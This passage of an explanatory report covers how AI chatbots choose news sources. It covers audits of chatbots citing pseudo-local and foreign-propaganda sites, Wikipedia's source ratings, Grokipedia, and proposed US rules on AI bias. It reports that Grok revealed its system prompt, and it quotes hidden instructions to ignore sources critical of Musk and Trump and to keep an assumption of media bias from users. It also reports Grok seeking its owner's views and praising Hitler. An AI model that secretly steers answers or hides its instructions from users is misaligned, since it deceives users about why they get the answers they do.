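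ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). The prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had picked in advance, so 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning ones, an engine that favored neither side could have produced about the same gap. A fairer comparison would divide each side's citations by the number of relevant articles it had published.

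NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the browser extension that rates chatbots' sources. But the American public broadcaster NPR found a similar problem with different sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claims to cover southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and linked to the Beacon.

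ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the candidates said she did not know who was behind them.

Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Both companies could find the sites on the web, so availability alone can't explain why ChatGPT cited them. OpenAI's system evidently let through sites that Google's ranked down or excluded. The Beacon's code describes its articles as news, and a system that accepted such descriptions without checking them would be easy to fool.

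The large audits can miss a site like the Beacon, which has 16 articles and is unlikely to appear in a rating service's database or on a list of news outlets. Yang's method would probably not have counted it as news, so his finding that AI engines rarely cite low-quality outlets doesn't cover such sites.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a broader test with an even higher failure rate. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least half of the election answers must have failed only for bias or sourcing. Those judgments depend on Forum AI's own standards, which makes the 90% figure harder to interpret.

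### Foreign propaganda

Counting citations can also make chatbots look worse than they are. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of chatbots' responses about global conflicts. But an answer can cite a Russian news agency to explain that the agency's claim is false.

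NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of whether AI answers challenge foreign propaganda. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when Russia had shelled it. In July 2026, the researchers put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

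In an NPR test of how well AI chatbots and search engines spot foreign propaganda, the chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, while the search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed when they appeared.

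The comparison favored the search engines, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. A single accurate link was enough to pass, whether or not a reader would have opened it. But some chatbot answers that avoided complete failure were not much help either. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. All 300 results come from 15 false stories, so a few unusual stories could have affected the comparison.

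Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. This is a fair criticism of the test, which shows how systems respond to people who have already heard a false story but not how often ordinary users encounter one. NewsGuard's involvement is less of a concern here than in its election audit, because it sells AI companies data about false claims, and a finding that chatbots already handle most of them well does little to help its sales.

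NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search results. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, or there may have been few reliable pages about those stories to find. Research by Morgan Wack and colleagues supports the second explanation. Abu-Fadel reports that models in their tests rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest.

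Results can also vary by chatbot and perhaps by language. When ChatGPT was asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it responded that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

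### What users open and what they believe

Few people open the sources. Aral and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center, which found that Google users in the United States clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since Google shows them more often for some kinds of questions, and those questions might lead to fewer clicks anyway.

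In the same paper, Aral and colleagues report that AI Overviews included references in 92% of answers on subjects other than Covid but only 50% of answers about Covid, which left users no cited source to check in the other half. Google also answered far more Covid queries with AI, up from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. The researchers link this increase to President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms to limit misinformation. That is possible, but they measured only before and well after the order, and Google expanded AI Overviews to other subjects in the same period. The sample also included only 74 Covid queries.

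Users don't seem to prefer answers that cite better or more balanced sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Users preferred longer answers, but neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a significant effect on their choice. The evidence on right-leaning outlets is weak because they received about 1% of news citations or less, so few users saw an answer that cited one. Still, the results suggest that a company that trains its system on users' preferences has little incentive to improve its sources.

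People can learn to recognize a dubious site if they spend time on it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which participants visited partisan sites that imitate local news. More than a third formed a good first impression, often because of a clean design or the lack of a paywall. By the end, most had a negative opinion, and the drawbacks they mentioned most often, such as a rarely updated homepage, became obvious only on repeat visits. Someone who sees the Kalamazoo Beacon cited in a chatbot's answer may never visit the site, and so may not notice these drawbacks.

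In a large experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding references to AI search results increased people's trust in those results, even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was larger for people with less education and for those who didn't work in technology. Many readers apparently treat a citation as a sign that someone has already checked the claim, rather than as a way to check it themselves.

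Other studies compare AI search with ordinary search. In two experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, people using AI search needed half as much time and were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that people using an AI system sought out a narrower range of views, and that a system whose answers favored one view tended to reinforce the beliefs of users who already held it.

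The answers themselves may also be narrower. Aral and colleagues measured how much the sentences in an AI Overview differ from one another in meaning, and did the same for the snippets in ordinary search results. The AI answers varied less in every subject, even after the researchers had a model paraphrase both kinds of text to remove differences in writing style. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the sentences in a coherent answer are meant to fit together, whereas search snippets come from unrelated pages and some may be irrelevant.

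These experiments varied the type of search tool, the links or the AI system's opinions. None varied only the political leaning of the cited outlets, so they cannot show whether left-leaning citations move people's views to the left. The election tests cannot show this either, because NewsGuard recorded which sites the chatbots cited but did not ask whether voters believed the answers. In a February 2026 Pew survey that Novaknown cites, 13% of American adults said they used chatbots to get news.

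## Wikipedia, Grokipedia and Grok: opposite rules on sources

Wikipedia influences AI systems through their training text, their quality filters and the sources they cite. The volunteers who decide what Wikipedia can cite therefore affect chatbots. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, thinks these volunteers trust the mainstream media far too much. xAI runs a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, and a chatbot, Grok, and has at times instructed Grok to distrust the media.

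### Five categories, decided by volunteers

In 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia started a list of the sources they kept arguing about, known as the perennial sources list. It covers only about 880 websites, and a site's absence from it implies nothing about the site's quality. The list has five categories:

| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it within its area of expertise | *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, *The Nation* |
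| Marginally reliable | They disagree about it, or it depends on the subject | *National Review*, Salon, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it and never use it for facts about a living person | Daily Kos, The Federalist, the Daily Wire |
| Deprecated | They may use it only in a few cases, such as uncontroversial facts about itself | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
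| Blacklisted | The software rejects links to it, usually because of spam | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

Wikipedia's volunteers and NewsGuard's paid journalists both rate China Daily above Newsmax. But NewsGuard scores the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos, while Wikipedia's editors have deprecated the Daily Caller and put Daily Kos one category higher.

Editors can still technically add links to a site that Wikipedia has deprecated, according to its page on deprecated sources. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources allows editors to cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, for its own opinions but not for facts. But Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median citation to it lasted less than a third as long as before.

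Any editor can question a source on a public noticeboard. Deprecation requires a "request for comment", a formal discussion that any editor can join. Someone then reads the arguments and decides whether there is a consensus, rather than simply counting votes. Editors generally expect either one such request or two significant discussions before a source is added to the list. Under the list's inclusion criteria, a discussion between two people can count as significant if its heading names the source. A few people can therefore settle the rating of an obscure site, though discussions of well-known outlets attract many more.

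The list is only an index, and editors are supposed to rely on the original discussions when in doubt. Any editor can reopen a question by starting a new discussion. In 2010, editors decided that Fox News was biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, partly because of the network's coverage of Covid and climate change. They rated it marginally reliable on those subjects in 2022 and generally unreliable by June 2024. Ratings can also apply to a limited period. The technology site CNET is generally reliable for articles published before October 2020 but not for those published since November 2022, when it started publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

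### Two months on the Anti-Defamation League

In April 2024, Wikipedia editors began discussing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organization that fights antisemitism. They judged its reliability separately for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism and its hate symbol database. About 120 editors took part over two months. Some defended the ADL on every subject, while others called it "categorically unreliable". Critics pointed out that the ADL had started to count pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and that some of its own staff had criticized statements by its chief executive.

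The administrator who assessed the arguments found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation without retracting it. In June, editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. They still consider it roughly reliable on antisemitism unrelated to Israel. They trust the database for basic facts about a symbol but not for the symbol's history.

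The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organizations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in such decisions, so the ADL's supporters have no higher authority to appeal to and would have to persuade editors in a new discussion. Stephen Harrison, who writes about Wikipedia for *Slate*, defended the decision, saying it was much narrower than the headlines suggested, but he thought editors could better explain why they don't always trust advocacy groups.

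Some of the complaints were about accuracy, which editors can check, but others depended on the definition of antisemitism that the ADL uses. Critics consider it too broad because people can use it to suppress pro-Palestinian speech. Whether someone thinks the ADL's incident totals are inflated can depend on whether they accept that definition. Editors also took a side in that argument when they rated the ADL unreliable on this subject.

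### The conservative critique

Conservative complaints about the list grew in 2019, when editors deprecated several pro-Trump outlets, including One America News Network and the Daily Caller. In 2025 the Media Research Center, which has also criticized NewsGuard, called the list a blacklist of conservative media. The *New York Post*, which editors consider generally unreliable except on entertainment, urged technology companies to block Wikipedia until it changed.

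The critics can point out that Wikipedia's editors rate *The Nation*, a left-wing opinion magazine, as generally reliable but its conservative counterpart, *National Review*, as only marginally reliable. Defenders of the list can reply that the *Wall Street Journal* and Britain's conservative *Daily Telegraph* are in the top category, and that editors have deprecated left-wing sites such as The Grayzone and MintPress News. The editors also distinguish bias from unreliability, as they did for Fox News in 2010. As with NewsGuard, such examples can't show whether the raters are equally strict with both sides.

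The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that the people who make these decisions have changed. As Wikipedia became less tolerant of fringe claims, many of the editors he calls the "pro-fringe camp" left. He includes supporters of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism in this camp. Conservatives could fairly object to that grouping. But his account supports one of their complaints, because a consensus among editors leaves out people who have given up editing.

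Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001 and left the next year, published nine proposals for reform in September 2025. He wants Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists, allow competing articles on the same subject and let the public rate articles. He also wants to replace consensus with a formal legislative process and have the most powerful editors, many of whom use pseudonyms, reveal who they are.

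Wikipedia editors usually reply to complaints about blacklists that most ratings are not bans and that anyone can read the discussions behind them. Without the list, editors would also have to repeat the same argument about an outlet on every article that cites it. Pseudonyms protect volunteers from retaliation. In January 2025, the Jewish newspaper *The Forward* reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify Wikipedia editors it accused of antisemitism. The critics still have a point about accountability, since readers can't check whether a pseudonymous editor has a conflict of interest.

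In August 2025, the Republican representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace opened a congressional inquiry into organized efforts to manipulate Wikipedia articles, including those about Israel. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records on editors who had broken the site's rules, including information that could identify them. The inquiry was mainly about editors' conduct, but in October the Republican senator Ted Cruz criticized Wikipedia's source ratings in a letter to the foundation about left-wing bias.

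### What Grokipedia cites

xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles written or adapted by Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of them over the next few days and compared them with Wikipedia's articles under the same titles. A notice on 56% of the articles says they are adapted from Wikipedia. Some of the others are partly copies too. An article about an Indian power station has no notice but repeats Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

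Grok seems to have rewritten articles on controversial subjects more heavily. About 93% of them have no Wikipedia notice, compared with 44% of all articles. The table uses the categories from Wikipedia's own source list:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
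| Articles that cite a blacklisted source, where Grokipedia has no Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but doubling the number of citations would only raise the share of articles that cite a blacklisted source from 0.6% to about 1.2%. On controversial subjects, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cite one.

Judging Grokipedia by a list that Wikipedia's editors wrote for themselves is partly circular. Blacklisting is also a poor measure of accuracy, because editors blacklist many sites for spam. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with Hause Lin's combined expert ratings, which run from 0 to 1. Sources rated 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap in the same direction. Grokipedia also cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34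 times, while Wikipedia cites neither. These citations are a tiny share of tens of millions, most of which go to sources that neither set of ratings covers.

A citation isn't always an endorsement, but Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count" conspiracy theory presents InfoWars's coverage of supposedly suspicious deaths without warning readers about the source.

Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites include 19 academic sites, compared with 2 for Wikipedia, and 29 mainstream news outlets, compared with 40. Someone who trusts research papers more than newspapers might consider this an improvement. However, Grokipedia also relies more on social media and other sites where users post their own material.

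Grokipedia even cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations between the chatbot and users of X, Musk's social network. One of these links, which looks like an ordinary citation to readers, supports a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. In the linked conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok described the results as "some solid, some speculative".

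Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, but he and Mantzarlis did the study independently and published their data and code. Taha Yasseri, who examined 1,800 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles, also concluded that Grokipedia derives heavily from Wikipedia and puts fluent writing ahead of attribution. Both studies cover the first version of Grokipedia, so its current articles may have better or worse sources.

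### Other chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Wikipedia's editors had deprecated Grokipedia by early 2026, and Jimmy Wales called it a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia in an interview for *Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From Musk's Grokipedia* (Sen and Strumpf, 2026). But The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports that products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity cite it as a source. According to The Verge, the search analytics company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Gemini, 7,700 from Copilot, 567 from AI Overviews and 2 from Perplexity. ChatGPT cited it most often.

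Grokipedia was still a minor source. The marketing firm Profound, quoted by Storyboard18, estimated that it received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Its use may have declined since. Stan Ventures, another marketing company, estimates that Grokipedia's mentions in AI Overviews peaked at 1,000 a day in January 2026 and fell to 132 by April. This estimate calls for some caution because the company dates the first mentions to early October 2025, before Grokipedia launched.

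Even occasional citations can hide where a claim came from. If ChatGPT cited the article on Verhofstadt, the user would see a link to an encyclopedia and have to follow two more links to find the request for dirt.

### February 2025: ignoring sources about Musk and Trump

xAI can also change which sources Grok trusts by editing its system prompt, hidden text that comes before each conversation and gives the model its role and rules. A new prompt takes effect without any retraining.

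In February 2025, an X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the prompt Grok used when it searched the web. VentureBeat quotes one line: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." xAI had not yet published its prompts, but it did not stop Grok from revealing them to users who asked.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). According to Windows Central, he also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" in a statement available in full at The Decoder (2025).

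The instruction selected sources by their conclusions, regardless of their quality. Suppose someone asks who spreads the most misinformation on X, and the search finds a careful study that names Musk and a careless blog post that names somebody else. Grok would have to ignore the study but could use the blog post. We can see that this is unequal treatment without rating either source's reliability, because the study would be acceptable if it named another person.

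If Babuschkin's account is accurate, one employee could make this change to a public chatbot without anyone's approval. In May, another unauthorized change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI then started publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

### July 2025: assuming the media are biased

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders notice the next change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", PolitiFact reported, citing *The Verge*. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the whole passage, which also called for "diverse sources representing all parties" on current events and disputed claims, and included the words "No need to repeat this to the user."

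Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", which probably explains the line. He had also objected to Grok's use of *Rolling Stone*, which Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable on sensitive political subjects.

The line can be defended as a reminder that newspaper opinions are opinions. It applied only to "subjective viewpoints", so Grok could still have relied on the media for facts. But models don't always separate facts from opinions, and the line did not tell Grok to apply the same assumption to politicians, think tanks or people posting on X. Telling Grok not to mention the assumption also made it harder for users to take it into account.

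Some users thought they saw the effect at once. One reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Wikipedia's editors have deprecated and blacklisted Heritage, so the two systems treated this source in opposite ways. But one answer can't show that the new line caused the citation. A good test would be to ask Grok the same questions many times with and without the line.

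On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the prompt. Willison first suspected that the behavior came from the line about media bias and another that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI instead blamed instructions that told Grok to imitate the tone of the posts it was replying to and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

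The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, describes two more changes. On July 11, xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. In the prompt for Grok 4, a new model released that month, xAI still warned that subjective media sources might be biased and asked for sources from all sides of a controversy (The Decoder).

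It isn't clear whether Grok still has this instruction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, lists December 2025 as the last update to xAI's public prompts. If xAI has changed the deployed prompts since then, the published ones no longer show Grok's current instructions about the media.

### What a published prompt reveals

When a company publishes a prompt with a dated history, critics can read the exact wording of a rule and see when the company changed it. Researchers with access to the same model can also test a line by removing it. Most companies don't allow this much scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their deployed models. ChatGPT could have had a similar instruction about Musk or the media, and outsiders could not have looked it up.

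But the published prompts can be incomplete. Willison noticed that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July 8 posts, had never appeared in xAI's public prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand. Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its chatbot Claude, but it leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and those descriptions may include instructions on searching.

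Even a complete prompt would not explain everything a model does. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 search X for Musk's own posts before answering questions about Israel, abortion and immigration. Its published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said that when users asked Grok for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk because it could identify xAI as its maker. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" (Willison, 2025).

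Training also affects how a model behaves. The programmer Ian Bicking said that a small change to the prompt would not make other companies' models praise Hitler. If he is right, the prompt triggered behavior that xAI's training had failed to prevent, and publishing the prompt could not have revealed that weakness in advance. Training may also give a model a preference for certain news outlets that its published prompt would not reveal.

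### Who can change the rules

Wikipedia publishes the reasons for its source ratings, but the editors who decide them are often anonymous. xAI's owner is publicly known, but the reasons for the company's changes usually become public only after a scandal, if at all. Meeting Sanger's demand for names would make Wikipedia more accountable. To become more accountable itself, xAI would have to publish the reasons for its changes as well as its prompts.

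Wikipedia doesn't guarantee outlets a chance to respond before editors rate them, whereas NewsGuard does before it marks an outlet down. An outlet's supporters can start a new discussion on Wikipedia, but they may lose to the same editors again. Editors reaffirmed their 2017 decision against the *Daily Mail* a year later. Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. Grok's instructions have no formal appeal process. After public criticism, xAI removed the February line within a day or so, but only because it agreed that the line was wrong.

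Control is also far more concentrated at xAI. One employee there protected Musk and Trump from criticism in Grok's answers, and Musk could order a similar change at any time. No single Wikipedia editor could have changed the ADL's rating over the objections of the others, although Wikipedia's decisions can reflect the politics of a self-selected group, and a few active editors may have more influence than the rules suggest. Concentrated control does make it easier to correct mistakes quickly. xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times in July 2025, whereas Wikipedia's editors took two months to decide about the ADL.

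## Rules from the United States and China on bias in AI

In the United States, a 2025 presidential order sets rules on bias for the AI that federal agencies buy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy that would apply to AI sold to anyone. China regulates training text and limits how much forbidden content a source can contain.

### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025, and it applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Its best-known example of bias is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The order attributes such distortions to diversity, equity and inclusion programs, and it criticizes ideas including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

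Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, prohibits a model from manipulating its answers in favor of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

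The principles can conflict when a system chooses sources. To put accuracy first, a system almost has to trust some outlets more than others. A developer that ranked Newsmax lower because of a low reliability score could cite the first principle, while a critic who considers the score partisan could cite the second.

The word "intentionally" also limits the neutrality principle. If a model learns in training to prefer certain outlets and no developer intended this, the preference doesn't clearly violate the principle, however much it affects the answers.

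In a memo dated December 11, 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and agencies must amend existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

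The memo relies mainly on documents rather than on a government test of neutrality. At a minimum, a vendor supplies its acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask about system prompts, changes made during training, and the results of bias tests, but it should not demand the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works.

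These documents may reveal little about sources. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies complains that agencies cannot inspect training datasets or retrieval systems, and cannot tell whether an answer relied heavily on a hostile government's media.

### From government purchases to the whole market

In the 2025 order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. On the day the budget office published its memo, he signed another order telling the FTC to explain how consumer law applies to AI models. That order targeted state laws that, in the administration's view, force companies to alter truthful answers.

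The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, with a nine-page *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its two commissioners both voted to seek comments, according to the FTC's announcement (2026), and the comment period ended on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal on August 31, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency intends to use existing law and would not bind courts.

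That law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their decisions.

The FTC's argument starts with what AI companies promise. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a trade press report, lists some of the marketing the FTC quotes, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC reasons that such claims, along with the basic appeal of a tool that answers questions, lead people to expect the most accurate answer the system can give.

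In the view of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company that advertises its chatbot as accurate can deceive users if it secretly steers answers toward an aim they didn't request and wouldn't expect, even if every sentence in those answers is true. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. The same reasoning applies to the choice of sources. Suppose a company secretly tells its chatbot to leave out sources that defend higher bus fares, because its staff oppose them. A user who asks why the town council raised the fare would get an answer chosen to serve the staff's aim.

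The last step is harm from relying on the answer. According to a Forbes column that the FTC cites, Anthropic's research found that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers further. If so, few of them would discover the omission.

Under this theory of deception, the FTC generally excludes errors that come from technical limits and concentrates on deliberate design, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. A preference for certain outlets that a model learned in training would therefore probably fall outside the policy too, at least until the company knew of it and still promised neutrality.

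### Colorado and two meanings of bias

The FTC's main example of outside pressure is a Colorado law on AI in important decisions such as hiring and housing. Colorado revised the law in May 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under it, AI companies can be liable if customers' use of their products results in discrimination. The FTC fears that companies will respond by altering accurate results, and argues that a state law can't excuse deception.

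Colorado's concerns include unequal outcomes, such as a hiring tool that rejects more women than men, while the FTC worries that a company will distort answers to equalize outcomes. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called state limits on algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling".

But correcting an unequal outcome can also make a system more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, makes this objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men because they applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Someone searching for the best candidate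 would have wanted LinkedIn to fix that. The FTC's complaint would be stronger if a company changed correct predictions just to make the totals equal.

### What disclosure would cure

A company could avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do. The FTC says such a disclosure must make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Neither a sentence in the terms of service nor a notice shown once and then contradicted by advertising would be enough. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

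In the bus fare example, the company might have to display "This assistant favors sources that oppose fare rises" near its answers. The company could easily write this because it knows what it did. A developer that has trained a model to be accurate, polite, safe and lawful would find it much harder to say when one aim overrode another.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the FTC doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". It is also unclear whether a general notice that a system follows antidiscrimination law would be enough. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line around bias "may be difficult to draw", but it considers a system forced to put one ideological aim above everything else to have crossed that line.

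Warnings that AI makes mistakes would not solve this problem, because they don't tell users when a chatbot's maker is trying to influence the answer. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes such warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies as evidence that the companies don't promise perfect accuracy, which is a good answer to a complaint about errors.

### Could ranking sources by reliability count as steering?

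The FTC's theory depends on a system's aim, not its technique, so a rule for ranking sources could count as steering. A rule that favors reliable sources normally serves the user's aim, because someone who asks a factual question presumably wants accurate sources. OpenAI also tells people that ChatGPT looks for reliable information. A secret rule that took 20 points off every conservative outlet's score would be much closer to what the FTC describes.

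The harder cases involve disputed scores, such as NewsGuard's, which don't measure only accuracy. The FTC's Omnicom order, which concerned advertising, treated judgments about the truthfulness of news as viewpoints. If the FTC took the same approach to AI, it might see an ideological aim in a developer's use of a purchased reliability score, even if the developer bought the score to improve accuracy. This is an inference, since the FTC has brought no such case against an AI company.

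The theory better fits Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI markets Grok as "truth-seeking", and few users would have expected a hidden rule like this. xAI could reply that one employee added it without permission.

The ACLU considers the choice of sources an editorial decision that the Constitution protects. As an example, it cites OpenAI's published guidelines for ChatGPT, which call for "evidence-based information from reliable sources". ICLE cites a court decision that treated Google's rankings as opinions about how significant websites are for a search. If judges extend that reasoning to chatbots, a company could favor one side's outlets, as a newspaper can. It could still be liable for a specific lie about how it ranks them.

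### The case for the proposal

Users usually cannot detect this kind of steering because they see an answer and perhaps a few links, but not the sources that a ranking rule removed or the hidden instructions behind the answer. Competition doesn't fully solve the problem. ICLE notes that Google quickly revised its chatbot after people criticized its ideologically charged false answers. Those errors were visible, but a chatbot that quietly leaves out one side's best source may never attract complaints.

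The proposal also lets companies build a conservative, progressive or religious chatbot if they are open about it. It relies on existing law, which the FTC has already used to pursue companies for exaggerating what their AI products can do, including one that misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

FDD supports the proposal but wants the FTC to go further. It asks for a label on answers that rely heavily on state-controlled media from hostile countries, and for companies to keep records of their main data sources to back up their claims of accuracy. FDD argues that the label would not require anyone to judge whether the information is true, but someone would still have to decide which governments are hostile, which outlets they control and how much reliance counts as heavy.

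### Would the state be judging truth?

Groups that rarely agree about regulation oppose the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

EFF and two other groups set out the full argument in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) by imagining the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning that satisfies the agency. The groups argue that most Americans would call this censorship, and they see no reason to treat an AI model differently.

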